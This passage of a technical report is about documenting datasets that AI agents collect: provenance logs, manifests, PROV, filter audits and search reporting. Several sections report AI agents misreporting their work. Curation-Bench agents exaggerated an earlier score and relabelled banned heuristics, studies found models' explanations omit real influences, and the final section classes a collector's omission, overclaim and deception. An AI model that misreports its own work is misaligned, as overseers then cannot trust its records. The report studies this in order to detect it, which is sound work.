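Toma and colleagues then tested whether a language model could write a card from developers' existing files. Their system, MCGenie, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the repositories of the same 48 models, without the existing cards but with any associated papers. Gemini had to cite a file for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain the answer.

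A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards free of errors and flagged between one and three faulty sections in each of the other 22. About 60% of the flagged errors were mismatches between a statement and the file it cited, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses, including one about a model's language specialisation based on its name. Nobody confirmed by hand that the flagged statements were wrong. One of the jurors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards. The jury had access only to the files that each card cited, so it could have missed contrary evidence elsewhere in the repository.

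Some errors came from sources that contradicted each other. The paper on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper describes audio input with 80 channels, but the configuration file for the version the card describes specifies 128. The generated card cited the paper and gave 80. Citations make such conflicts easier to find, but the model can't determine from them which source is current. The same problem could occur if a collector changed its filtering rules halfway through a run, so that an early plan conflicted with a later script.

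### Weak points in the evidence

Much of the reference material began as model output. In CroissantMiner, people corrected drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and replaced 12.3% of the entries with a value of their own. To see how much the first draft mattered, Arda and colleagues had 10 of the papers annotated again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. On those papers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The order of the other systems barely changed, so the comparison between designs looks sound. Arda and colleagues left Sonnet 4.5 out of the main ranking because it had written the first drafts of the reference entries.

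The experiment's reviewers worked from the same papers under the same rules, but their reference answers differed noticeably depending on which model had written the draft. Part of the difference is probably wording, or a choice between two acceptable values. But a reviewer who approves a machine-written datasheet evidently leaves much of the draft in place, including choices the reviewer might not have made alone.

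Language models alone wrote MetaGAI's reference cards. Two human raters preferred these cards to unedited drafts in a sample of 100, although their scores correlated only moderately (0.44). One rater gave Qwen3-30B-A3B's cards 4.36, the same score as one of the two sets of reference cards. When a model's cards score as high as the reference cards, completeness measures how closely one model's choice of fields matches another's.

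Language models also graded most of the results. In a check of 200 difficult entries, the CroissantMiner judge matched the human consensus rating 71.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as two people agreed with each other. The judge was more lenient than the human consensus in 45 of the 57 disagreements, so the scores for responsible-AI fields may be somewhat too high.

Automatic similarity scores are the least reliable evidence because they compare wording or general meaning rather than facts. In MetaGAI, Mistral-Small-24B got the highest word-overlap score for data cards by copying text verbatim, but it was among the weakest on judged quality. *Unlocking Model Insights* (Singh, Lodwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an answer that named the wrong test dataset and still scored 0.795 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. MCGenie's cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the originals,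 but several of the highest-scoring sections matched because they were nearly empty in both versions.

### A collector with no paper to read

All of these tests gave the language model something a person had written about the dataset or model. A collector documenting a new dataset has the run log, the data and whatever remains of the run in its working context. It may have learned from training what dataset cards usually contain, but not what happened in this run.

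The nearest evidence comes from a further test of MCGenie, in which Toma and colleagues removed the paper from the 26 repositories that had one and had the model write the cards again from the remaining files. The section on why the developers chose the training data was blank in all 26 new cards, compared with 21 of 48 when the model had every file. The ethics section was blank in 18 of 26, compared with 15 of 48. The section on how the developers prepared the training data was blank about as often as before, in 4 of 26 cards compared with 7 of 48. The model could still use technical files to describe what happened to the data, but those files rarely contained the reasons for it. A run log will probably have the same limitation unless the harness also stores the operator's request and the collector's reasons at the time.

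However, the language model did fill in some unsupported fields. Even without the papers, it supplied a primary intended use for all 26 models. Some repositories may have made the use obvious, but an AI collector could just as easily infer a purpose from the data it gathered, and a reader would mistake that inference for the operator's intention.

Language models are unreliable at filling in documentation without records to draw on. Singh and colleagues asked four early language models 20 questions about published models, and an expert graded the answers for five of the published models. ChatGPT-3.5, the best of the four, was completely correct 25% of the time and completely wrong 32%. It often answered that developers had used three V100 graphics chips for training, whichever model the question was about. Current systems have learned far more about well-known models, but no system can have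 learned during training about a dataset created afterwards. For such a dataset, training can supply only a typical answer, which is likely to be most plausible when the dataset is unremarkable.

For logged fields, the log can take the place of the paper. A statement is then faithful if a log entry supports it, and the results from CroissantMiner suggest giving the model all the fields and the full log in one call. None of these studies tested that approach, and a long run could produce a log too large to read at once. The system would then have to select passages again and could miss facts in the log. For fields that can be read directly from the files, Arda and colleagues suggest using ordinary software such as Croissant Baker alongside the language model.

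Fields that require judgement are harder to check, because there may be no independent source to compare them with. If the collector misread a licence and its own notes serve as the source, the datasheet can match the notes and still be wrong. Completeness has no obvious reference either. An operator could count how many of the template's fields are filled in, but should then accept "unknown" with a reason as an answer, or the measure will reward guessing. A collector may also leave out facts about its own conduct, a risk that doesn't arise when a model summarises someone else's paper.

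Human review is weaker in this setting as well. Arda and colleagues regard a score of 0.709 as too low for unattended use and recommend that the system draft the card and direct the dataset's authors to the fields where it does worst. Those authors can correct a wrong collection date because they were there, but an operator who did not watch the run may approve a wrong entry because it reads well. The review form therefore needs to show the supporting log entry or data sample beside each value and mark the values that have neither.

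## Filling in the datasheet from logs and files

If the harness has recorded the run and the operator has kept the files, ordinary software can fill in much of a datasheet, including the logged and measured fields. The language model then fills in only the fields that require judgment. This keeps the model from guessing a date or miscounting the documents, and lets a reviewer see where each value came from. It doesn't correct errors in the log or in the fields the model still writes.

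### From run log to datasheet

The procedure has five steps.

1. The harness records each search query, fetch and transformation as it happens, including searches that led to nothing. For a fetch, it stores the address, the time, the server's response and a hash of the bytes received. For a transformation, such as removing duplicates, it stores the script's version and hashes of the files before and after.
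2. Software hashes every item in the finished dataset and adds a line to the manifest with the hash, the item's source and the number of the log entry that produced it.
3. Software copies the logged fields from the run log and computes the measured fields from the files in the manifest. If neither contains a value, it marks the field as not captured.
4. The model drafts the judged fields. It can read the completed fields but not change them, and it must attach a pointer to each statement, leading to a log entry, a measurement or a sample of the data. The operator supplies the answers that only an operator has.
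5. Software hashes the manifest and writes the result into the datasheet, which the operator then signs.

The fifth step ties the document to one exact version of the data. If item *i* has source sᵢ and hash hᵢ, the manifest's hash is

M = H(s₁, h₁, s₂, h₂, …, sₙ, hₙ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing one word in one document changes that document's hash, and therefore M. Anyone with the data and the manifest can recompute the hashes and compare M with the value in the datasheet. The datasheet has to stay out of the manifest, because writing M into it would change M. Each update to the data needs a new manifest and a new value of M.

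The Croissant file entries that Akhtar and colleagues describe already contain much of the information in a manifest line. But one file can contain a million web pages, so a collector may need a separate manifest with a line for each page.

In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) propose writing each image's history into its file instead, so that copying the image also copies the history. They tried this by hand on a generated picture and warn that storing and reading such records could be difficult for hundreds of thousands of images. Embedding also changes the file, so the software would have to compute the hash afterwards.

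Software that can mark a value as not captured does not have to fill the gap with a plausible default. *Workflow Cards* (2026) presents a template for summarising a computing run from its records. The template uses a tilde for any value that the recording software did not capture, so readers can tell a gap in the records from a value of zero.

### Croissant Baker

Croissant Baker, which Arda and colleagues suggest using alongside a language model, is the closest working example of the second and third steps. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (*Croissant Baker*, 2026) released the tool in May 2026 for organisations such as hospitals that can't upload their data to a public platform. It reads a folder of files on the user's computer and writes a Croissant record without calling a language model.

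The tool works in four stages. It first finds every file and computes its size and SHA-256 hash, leaving compressed files compressed so that anyone can check the hash against the original download. It then matches each file to a handler, a piece of code for one format. The handler extracts the file's structure, such as column names, data types and row counts. Finally, the tool assembles the record and validates it.

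Handlers matter because generic software can misread a file. For example, one hospital dataset stores times as minutes since admission. Kaggle's automatic metadata labelled four of its time columns as dates, while Croissant Baker correctly labelled them as whole numbers.

Al Attrach and colleagues tested the tool on more than 140 datasets. For 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 papers, they compared its output with the Croissant files submitted with the papers. The tool produced a valid record for 24, and the data types agreed for 97.9% of 235 shared fields, counting closely related numeric types as a match. The other dataset was in an unsupported format, so the tool stopped with an error message without writing any output.

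On 55 genomics datasets, the tool recovered all 819 column names and matched the producers' data types for 798 columns. In the other 21, the producers had labelled whole numbers as decimals, so the tool's labels were arguably more accurate. A laptop processed a 9.92-gigabyte hospital dataset in 13.3 seconds, which is fast enough to repeat for every new version of a dataset.

These accuracy figures cover only the names and types of columns, a small part of any datasheet. The tool can also get a type wrong because it samples only some rows, and it doesn't detect links between tables. Al Attrach and colleagues add that datasheets and data cards are still needed to explain how people collected the data and whom it covers.

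The user has to type in the description, citation, licence and creator, so every value in the record comes from either a file's contents or an explicit input, and an auditor can tell which. This safeguard is weaker when the user is an AI collector, because the tool would accept a licence typed by a model just as it would one typed by a lawyer. The datasheet should therefore name who supplied each input.

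Al Attrach and colleagues also propose an extension in which a language model would suggest these values from public sources, such as repository pages and the medical index PubMed, and a person would have to review every suggestion. The code that extracts the structure would stay the same. The extension is only a design so far, with no results on how accurate the suggestions are or how carefully people review them. It also wouldn't help with a newly built dataset, which has no public description to look up.

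### Content digests in an automated training system

Croissant Baker starts with a finished folder, so it can't record how the files got there. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that covers more of the collection. Its agent started with a small language model and a set of target benchmarks, but no training data. The agent searched the internet for datasets, compared examples from them and wrote prompts for generating more data. Fixed software then loaded and converted the data, rejected sources without usable answers and ran the training.

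The agent's instructions required it to record each dataset's identity, revision, split, licence and column mapping. The dataset name and revision are much easier to trust than the licence, because the software would give an error if it tried to load a dataset or revision that doesn't exist. A wrong licence wouldn't cause an error, since training doesn't depend on it. An operator who copies these entries into a datasheet should therefore also keep a copy of the licence page.

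When the agent handed over its choices, the software recorded a content digest, or hash, of "every source and method contract". Liu and colleagues state that this makes the exact training data of each reported run reproducible and open to audit. But if the digest covers only a source's specification, such as its name and revision, an auditor still needs the host to keep that revision available.

Some of the training data also doesn't exist at the handover, because the system generates it later, partly from the mistakes of the latest model it has trained. A hash of the prompts and sources can't verify the text that a model will write from them, so the software has to hash those examples as soon as it creates them.

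Automatic checks on generated data also produce numbers that can go in a datasheet. In one run, the system generated 350 examples of tool use, and 331 passed the check. The datasheet should state what the check tested, which here was whether the tool call had the required format. For corrected science questions, the software compared the final answer letter with a reference answer, so an example with faulty reasoning could still count as verified if the letter was right.

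### The W3C PROV model

Software needs a common vocabulary to join log entries, manifests and digests into one history. The usual choice is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in April 2013. It consists of twelve documents, four of them formal W3C Recommendations, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. PROV describes a history with three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

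*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model with an example in which a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The table shows this example next to its equivalent for a collector.

| PROV element | Newspaper chart | Collector's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Government crime data, list of regions, regional totals, chart | Downloaded page, filtered text |
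| Activities | Adding up the figures by region, drawing the chart | Fetching the page, filtering it |
| Agents | Derek, who made the chart, and his employer | The collector and the operator |
| "Used" link | The adding-up used the crime data and the list of regions | The filtering used the downloaded page |
| "Generated" link | The adding-up generated the regional totals | The filtering generated the filtered text |
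| "Acted on behalf of" link | Derek acted for his employer | The collector acted for the operator |

The blogger can follow the links back from the chart to the regional totals and then to the government data, checking each stage for the error. An auditor can do the same with a suspicious document in a training set. The "acted on behalf of" link is particularly useful for a collector because it puts the responsible operator in the same record as the software that acted.

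MLCommons recommends PROV for provenance entries in Croissant 1.1, which can be as specific as a single column or value. One example in the specification links a data file to the web crawl that fetched it, the time the crawl ended and the organisation responsible. MLCommons reports that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, has adopted Croissant 1.1 metadata.

Standard PROV has no specific terms for prompts or calls to a language model. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) add them in *PROV-AGENT*. A programmer puts a one-line marker on each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software records the tool's inputs and outputs, the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Their test case is a metal 3D printer for which a model chooses the settings layer by layer, so one bad decision can affect later layers. They show that a user could trace such a decision back to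 its prompt, but they don't measure how complete the records are. Their first version stored only an agent's name and identifier, which is too little for a datasheet that should include the collector's instructions and permissions.

### Append-only logs and signed attestations

PROV entries are ordinary text, and anyone who can edit the file can rewrite the history. An append-only log makes such changes detectable. In a common design, each new entry eₙ goes into a running hash together with the previous hash:

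cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Editing or deleting an early entry changes every later hash. This reveals tampering only if someone outside the operator's control, such as an auditor, regularly receives the latest hash, because otherwise the operator could alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. An auditor with the hash can verify that nobody has changed the entries up to that point since receiving it, but not that the entries were true or that the harness recorded everything.

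A signed attestation is a digitally signed statement, such as "this datasheet belongs to the manifest with hash M." The signature proves that someone with the signing key approved that exact wording. It is worth little if the collector can use the key, because the collector could then approve its own account. The harness should sign the log and the operator should sign the datasheet, using keys that the collector can't access.

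The limits of both tools are familiar from other fields. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, considers using them to record how members of the public influence AI projects. He notes that they support the integrity of a file's history but can't record whether a contribution influenced the system.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The most serious gaps are actions that the harness doesn't record. *AgentWorld* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records coding agents through a proxy, a program that relays their calls to a language model. The proxy captures a tool's output only if the agent includes it in a later call, so pages that a collector's script downloaded could be missing from the log. In PROV-AGENT, a tool that the programmer hasn't marked leaves no tool record.

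Operators can narrow the gap by running the collector in an isolated environment whose only internet connection passes through a recording proxy. The proxy then logs every download, whichever tool made it. The log still omits files already on the machine and text that the collector writes from memory. Software can help find these cases by listing every item in the manifest that has no matching log entry.

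Logs can also become too large for a model to read. *Workflow Cards* tests one solution on a climate forecasting run. Software condensed the individual task records into a card of counts, durations and ranges, which two language models used to answer 17 questions about the run. The models also answered the questions by querying the full database, given a description of its structure but not the records themselves. The average score was about 0.87 out of 1 with the card and 0.45 with the database. The test covered only one run. The two models also graded the answers, although the one human rater saw the same pattern.

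Condensing a log loses detail. If a card reports that 39,998 downloads succeeded and two failed, the reader can't tell which two failed or whether any download came from an unsuitable site. Each figure therefore needs a link to its log entries, and the model that drafts the fields that require judgment needs to be able to open those entries.

Sources can change after the collector retrieves them, so an address alone doesn't identify what the collector read. Gil and Miles explain that PROV treats a web page and each of its versions as separate entities. A hash of the original page can show that today's page is different, but it can't be used to recover the old text, and the difference may be only a new advertisement or timestamp. Where the law and the licence allow, the operator should keep the original bytes, along with a second hash of the extracted text alone.

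A record can be perfectly preserved and still be wrong. In the example by Vonderhaar and colleagues, the record inside a picture of two dogs gives the image's name as "image_of_person". Checking the file's hash would not catch this error, because a hash only shows whether the file has changed.

A sample card in *Workflow Cards* contains a less obvious discrepancy. It describes an output file as a complete seven-day climate forecast in 28 steps but gives its size as 1,500 bytes. The card says the file is small because it stores only the predicted values. That seems implausible, because the file has only about 54 bytes per step, compared with more than 8 million bytes for the starting conditions. The file may be a stand-in from a trial run. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the card includes a measured size next to the description.

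Pointers to log entries have a similar weakness. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, finds that PROV can express that an agent used or produced something, but cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Suppose a datasheet lists a forum's terms as allowing model training and points to the log entry for the terms page. The entry shows that the collector fetched the page, but someone still has to read the terms to check whether they allow training.

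## Recording search queries, reasons for selection and rejected data

Every figure in a datasheet can be correct even if the datasheet doesn't show how selective the collection was. Suppose 1% of a collector's medical conversations are in Spanish. The collector may have found few Spanish pages, or it may have found many and rejected most of them because its quality rule suited English text. The resulting files could be the same in both cases, and so could any datasheet fields measured from them. To tell which happened, an auditor needs to know what the collector searched for, what it found and why it rejected the pages it didn't keep.

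### What a word blocklist removed from C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) shows how much a filter can hide. It is a large collection of English web text, built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used to train models such as Google's T5. One of its filters discarded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter.

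The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. Nobody could have measured these losses from the final corpus alone. The removed documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

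The filter removed much text that it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a document removed. They also read a sample of removed documents by hand and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

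They also estimated each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English accounts for 0.07% of documents in the final corpus. These figures imply that its share would have been only about 0.11% without the blocklist, so most of the scarcity must have another cause. The crawl or the other filters may be responsible, or the dialect model may have misjudged web pages because it was trained on tweets. An auditor who had only the 0.07% figure could not have separated the blocklist's effect from these other possible causes.

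Dodge and colleagues argue that documentation for a web corpus should cover the excluded data as well as the sources and the included text. They could study the exclusions two years later because Common Crawl had archived the snapshot and the filters were ordinary code, although rerunning that code cost thousands of dollars. A collector that searches the live web leaves no such snapshot, and if a model chose what to exclude, rerunning it may not reproduce its choices. The harness therefore has to record exclusions as they happen.

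The record of rejected data needs a reason for each exclusion, because the reason may be unrelated to quality. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocked Wikipedia only because the team planned to add Wikipedia text from another source. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a similar exclusion. Without the stated reason, someone who noticed that Wikipedia was missing from either corpus might conclude that the developers considered it unsuitable.

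The harness should also store the exact version of any list it uses. The Japanese team used UT1, a set of blocklists that schools use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), UT1's maintainer updates it two or three times a week, so the name alone doesn't identify which sites it blocked on a given day.

### Reporting a search as systematic reviewers do

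Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem in systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question. A review's conclusions depend on where the reviewers searched and what they excluded. PRISMA is a widely used set of reporting guidelines for these reviews, and *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) adds a 16-item checklist for reporting the search. The guidelines are for people searching for studies, so applying them to AI collectors is an analogy rather than a tested method.

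Under the checklist, reviewers copy each query exactly as they ran it. They name the database and the platform, give the date of the last search, justify any limits and count the records from each source. For a general web search, they also say how many results they examined and whether they took steps to reduce personalisation. Rethlefsen and colleagues give the example of a review that reports its Google query, the month of the search and the number of results screened, which was the first 20.

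A harness could record the same details for a collector, along with the region and language settings of the search service. The number of results examined is especially important, because if the collector opens only the first 20, much of the selection depends on the search engine's ranking.

People often report searches badly. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64% of reviews co-authored by librarians had reproducible searches. A harness that copies every query should record searches more reliably. The checklist does not require reviewers to explain their choice of search terms, although its developers say these explanations give readers a great deal of insight. A collector often bases its next query on the results of the last one, so the harness can store what the model had seen when it wrote each query. This gives an auditor some of the context without relying on the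 model's explanation.

A list of queries doesn't show which relevant sources the search missed. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* describes a partial remedy, testing whether the search finds items the reviewers already know are relevant. In its example, a review of bladder treatments, the search found all eight known studies, but five had helped the reviewers choose their search terms, so only the other three were an independent test. An operator could prepare a similar list of relevant sources and keep it from the collector until the search is over.

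Reviewers who follow PRISMA report how many records they excluded at each stage and the main reasons. Where relevant, they separate exclusions made by people from those made by software. They also list studies that seemed to qualify but did not, with the reason for each. The equivalent for a data collector would be a list of documents that failed a rule but would have passed with a slightly different threshold.

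### Balancing the counts and checking the rejects

Suppose a collector finds 120,000 addresses and ends up with 25,000 documents. Its datasheet could report the run like this:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses found | 120,000 |
| Not fetched | 30,000 |
| Fetched | 90,000 |
| Rejected as duplicates | 30,000 |
| Rejected by the quality rule | 35,000 |
| Kept | 25,000 |

The counts have to balance at each stage:

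120,000 found = 90,000 fetched + 30,000 not fetched

90,000 fetched = 30,000 duplicates + 35,000 failed the quality rule + 25,000 kept

If the datasheet omitted the addresses that the collector did not fetch, the listed outcomes would total only 90,000, and a reader would know that something was missing. PRISMA's flow diagram has a separate box for reports that reviewers could not retrieve. A collector's datasheet should go further and break down the 30,000 unfetched addresses by cause, because a broken link, a login page and an exhausted budget leave different gaps in the dataset.

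Counts add up only if they use the same unit. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) describes flow diagrams in which reviewers assessed 50 reports, excluded 40 and included eight studies. The ten remaining reports covered eight studies because two of the studies each appeared in two reports. A collector would create the same confusion if it split one page into several training examples, so the datasheet should count both pages and examples.

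Each rejected item also needs exactly one reason for rejection. The datasheet should state the order of the tests, because a document that is both a duplicate and low in quality counts under whichever test comes first. Raw counts are clearer than percentages, which can leave it uncertain what total they refer to. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports removing about 50% of documents for not being English, 24% of the remainder for low quality and 12% for being duplicates. Duplicates account for 12 of every 100 original documents if the 12% refers to the original collection, but only about five if it refers to what was left after the other two steps.

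Even when the numbers add up, the quality rule may have rejected good documents. Systematic reviewers sometimes have a second person check a random sample of the screening decisions, or every excluded record. An operator can do the same with the 35,000 quality rejects. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and decides that 60 should have stayed. The estimated error rate is

p = 60 ÷ 400 = 0.15

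and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035

The rule was therefore wrong about an estimated 15% of the documents it rejected, give or take 3.5 percentage points. That is about 5,250 of the 35,000, with a range of roughly 4,000 to 6,500. If all 25,000 accepted documents belong in the dataset, the rule rejected about 17% of the suitable documents that the collector had fetched and not discarded as duplicates.

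The margin accounts for sampling error but not for the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer caught every wrongly rejected document but also marked 5% of the correctly rejected ones for restoration, the true error rate would be about 10.5%, or 3,700 documents, which is outside the range just given. The reviewer therefore needs a written standard, and the collector should not review its own rejections.

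An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 20 of the 400 sampled documents are in a minority dialect and 12 of those were wrongly rejected. The estimated error rate for the dialect is 60%, but the margin of error is about 21 points. An operator who cares about a particular language or type of source should take a separate, larger sample from it, though even that sample may miss very rare items.

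### Reasons for selection in Curation-Bench

Counts and samples show the effect of a collector's rules but not why the collector chose them. The closest test of agents' reasons for selecting data is Curation-Bench, a June 2026 benchmark in which Kang and colleagues had agents select 10,000 examples from a fixed pool. The benchmark also fixes the starting model, training recipe and tests, so the agent can change only the data. In the main experiment, the model learned to answer questions about pictures.

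In each iteration, the agent writes a selection script and runs it. The harness checks the selection's format, size and overlap with test questions, then trains a fresh copy of the model on it and returns the model's scores on eight benchmarks. The agent writes a note giving its hypothesis, evidence and next step before trying again. A standard session has ten iterations.

The harness stores the results of each step for every iteration, so it keeps unsuccessful selection policies as well as the final one. In one session, Claude Code tried ten policies and discarded five after seeing their scores. If a datasheet described only the final policy, readers would not know that the agent had picked it as the best of ten on the same tests, which probably makes its score somewhat higher than it would be on new tests.

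Given only the basic task, the agents often gave reasons that would suit almost any dataset, such as increasing diversity or filtering out low-quality examples. To measure this, Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label an iteration as grounded if concrete evidence justified it, such as errors in an earlier run or a published method. They then gave Claude Code different instructions and compared the results.

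| Instructions | Grounded iterations | Mean best score | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task only | 57% | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 51% | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 70% | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 |
| Must cite evidence for every change | 91% | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method | 100% | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 |

For comparison, random selections of the same size averaged 31.9. Requiring evidence made the agents' reasons more specific but did not reliably improve the data. One of the two strict conditions lowered the mean score by 0.8 points. The other produced the best single result, 34.9, but another of its sessions reached only 32.6. Kang and colleagues note that the strict instructions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference affected the scores.

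The higher rate of grounding is useful for documentation even without better scores, because an auditor can check a specific reason against a log, while one like "increase diversity" is too vague to check. But a grounded reason can still contain errors. In one note that Kang and colleagues reproduce, the agent cites an earlier run in which the score on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, fell from 34.7 to 26.0. The stored score for that run is 28.7. The agent exaggerated a real fall, and an auditor can tell only because the harness kept the scores separately from the note.

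In the same note, the agent predicts that moving 200 examples from one source to another will slightly raise the average score. The average rose 0.2 points above the best earlier run, but it had fallen 0.8 points when the agent repeated that earlier run with a different random seed. The gain is much smaller than this chance variation, so it is weak evidence for the agent's explanation. A datasheet that listed the hypothesis as confirmed would make the selection seem better justified than it was.

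### Whether stated reasons explain the choice

Kang and colleagues argue that their records make training pipelines easier to audit by showing why an agent selected a dataset. *Building AI-Ready Data Systems for Space Life Sciences* (Costes, Garcia Busto and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists auditable records of agents' reasoning among the data requirements for AI agents in that field. Auditing with such records assumes that an agent's written reasoning reflects what led to its choice.

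Experiments show that language models can give coherent reasons that leave out what influenced them, which is grounds for doubting the reasons a collector records. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that when a hint in the prompt had swayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the rates may not apply to a current collector choosing data.

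Curation-Bench has a milder version of the problem. When Kang and colleagues told agents to avoid simple heuristics such as length limits, the agents sometimes renamed them "quality criteria" or used them indirectly. A datasheet based on the notes might then list quality as the selection criterion when the script had used length. Readers can find the actual criterion in the stored script, since that code selected the data.

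How far readers can trust a written reason depends on whether code or a model made the decision. If a script drops every document under 50 words, the harness can log the rule it applied, and that rule is the reason for the rejection. The agent's explanation for choosing 50 words is still only its own account. If a model reads a document and rejects it, its reason for that rejection is also only its own account. The datasheet should label this as a stated reason, and the harness should keep the text that the model saw.

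Operators can also test stated reasons by changing one detail at a time. For example, if a collector rejected some forum posts and recorded poor writing as the reason, the operator can resubmit the posts both unchanged and with a university's web address attached. If the collector accepts many more of the posts with the address, the address influenced its decisions, whatever reason it recorded. This test detects only the influences that someone thought to vary, so a collector that passes may still have left others out of its stated reasons.

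### The cost of keeping rejected data

All these checks need some record of the rejects, but keeping everything can take a lot of storage. Compressed, the final C4 takes up 305 gigabytes, while the English text before cleaning takes up 2.3 terabytes, more than seven times as much. Keeping the rejects from a single filter takes far less space. The version of C4 made without the blocklist is 380 gigabytes, so the documents that the blocklist removed add only about 75 gigabytes. Dodge and colleagues clustered 100,000 rejected documents by topic, and a sample of that many documents with the same average size would take up about a quarter of a gigabyte.

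Privacy is often a harder problem than storage. A collector may reject a page because it contains medical details or home addresses, and keeping a copy defeats part of the purpose of rejecting it. The people concerned may also have a legal right to have the copy deleted.

Some rejected data is itself hazardous, such as malware or instructions for making weapons. An archive sorted by reason for rejection would gather this material in one place, labelled and easy to find. Other material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is generally illegal to keep.

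Cheaper records support fewer checks:

| What the harness keeps | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by reason | Check that the totals balance | No way to judge individual rejections |
| Address, hash and reason for every reject | See which sites lost most; revisit surviving pages | Pages change or disappear |
| Full text of a random sample | Estimate how often each rule was wrong | Few examples from small groups |
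| Full text of every reject | Rerun the filter or try another | Storage, privacy and hazard |

A record that stores only web addresses quickly loses value. For a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used DataComp, a pool of 12.8 million image and caption pairs published in 2023 as a list of links. They could recover only 8.77 million pairs because 31.5% of the links were dead. A list of rejected addresses would decay in the same way, and the missing pages might not be typical of the rest.

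For most collectors, a sensible compromise is to keep counts for everything, an address, hash and reason for each ordinary reject, and the full text of a random sample for each reason. The harness has to draw the sample during the run, while the text is still available, and the collector should have no influence over it. One method is to keep every reject whose hexadecimal hash ends in zero. That would keep about one document in 16, or some 2,200 of the 35,000 quality rejects in the example, enough to supply the 400 for review. An auditor with the full list of hashes could then confirm that no document was missing from the sample.

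Personal and hazardous material needs separate treatment. The operator can restrict access to the sample and delete the text after the review, keeping only the reviewer's verdicts. For material that is illegal or too dangerous to hold, the harness should record only how many items were rejected and under which rule, unless the law requires the operator to preserve or report more. Auditors can't check those rejections directly, but they can test the rule on harmless documents that resemble the banned material and count how many it wrongly removes.

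## Omission and misreporting by the system that collected the data

A datasheet can be misleading even if the operator logs every query and rejection, because the AI system that collected the data writes part of the datasheet, describing its own work. The best evidence on how accurately AI systems report their own work comes from studies of agents that trained models, reviewed files or wrote code. Researchers compared what those agents did with what they reported, but did not ask them to write datasheets.

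### Mistake, omission, overclaim and deception

Suppose an operator asks an AI system to search 500 forum posts for personal information before adding them to a dataset. The system's datasheet could mislead readers in four ways.

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The collector searched all 500 posts and reports no phone numbers, but its search missed foreign formats | The log shows the search, and the data contains the numbers |
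| Omission | The collector searched 300 posts, and the datasheet describes the search without mentioning the other 200 | The log shows a gap that the datasheet leaves out |
| Overclaim | The collector searched 300 posts and writes that it searched 500 | The log contradicts the statement |
| Deliberate deception | The collector writes that it searched 500 posts so that the reader will believe something the model judges to be false | The log contradicts the statement, and other evidence shows what the model judged and aimed at when it wrote |

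The log and the data are enough to identify a mistake, an omission or an overclaim, but not to establish intent. Calling a mistake "honest" is therefore an assumption, because the model may have detected the foreign numbers and not reported them.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose a stricter test for dishonesty. For any statement p, they compare the model's judgement of p at the time of reporting with what the report says about p. Each takes the value 1 if it affirms the statement and 0 if it denies it. Where the task requires faithful reporting, an "honesty bug" exists if

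S(judgement, p) ≠ S(report, p)

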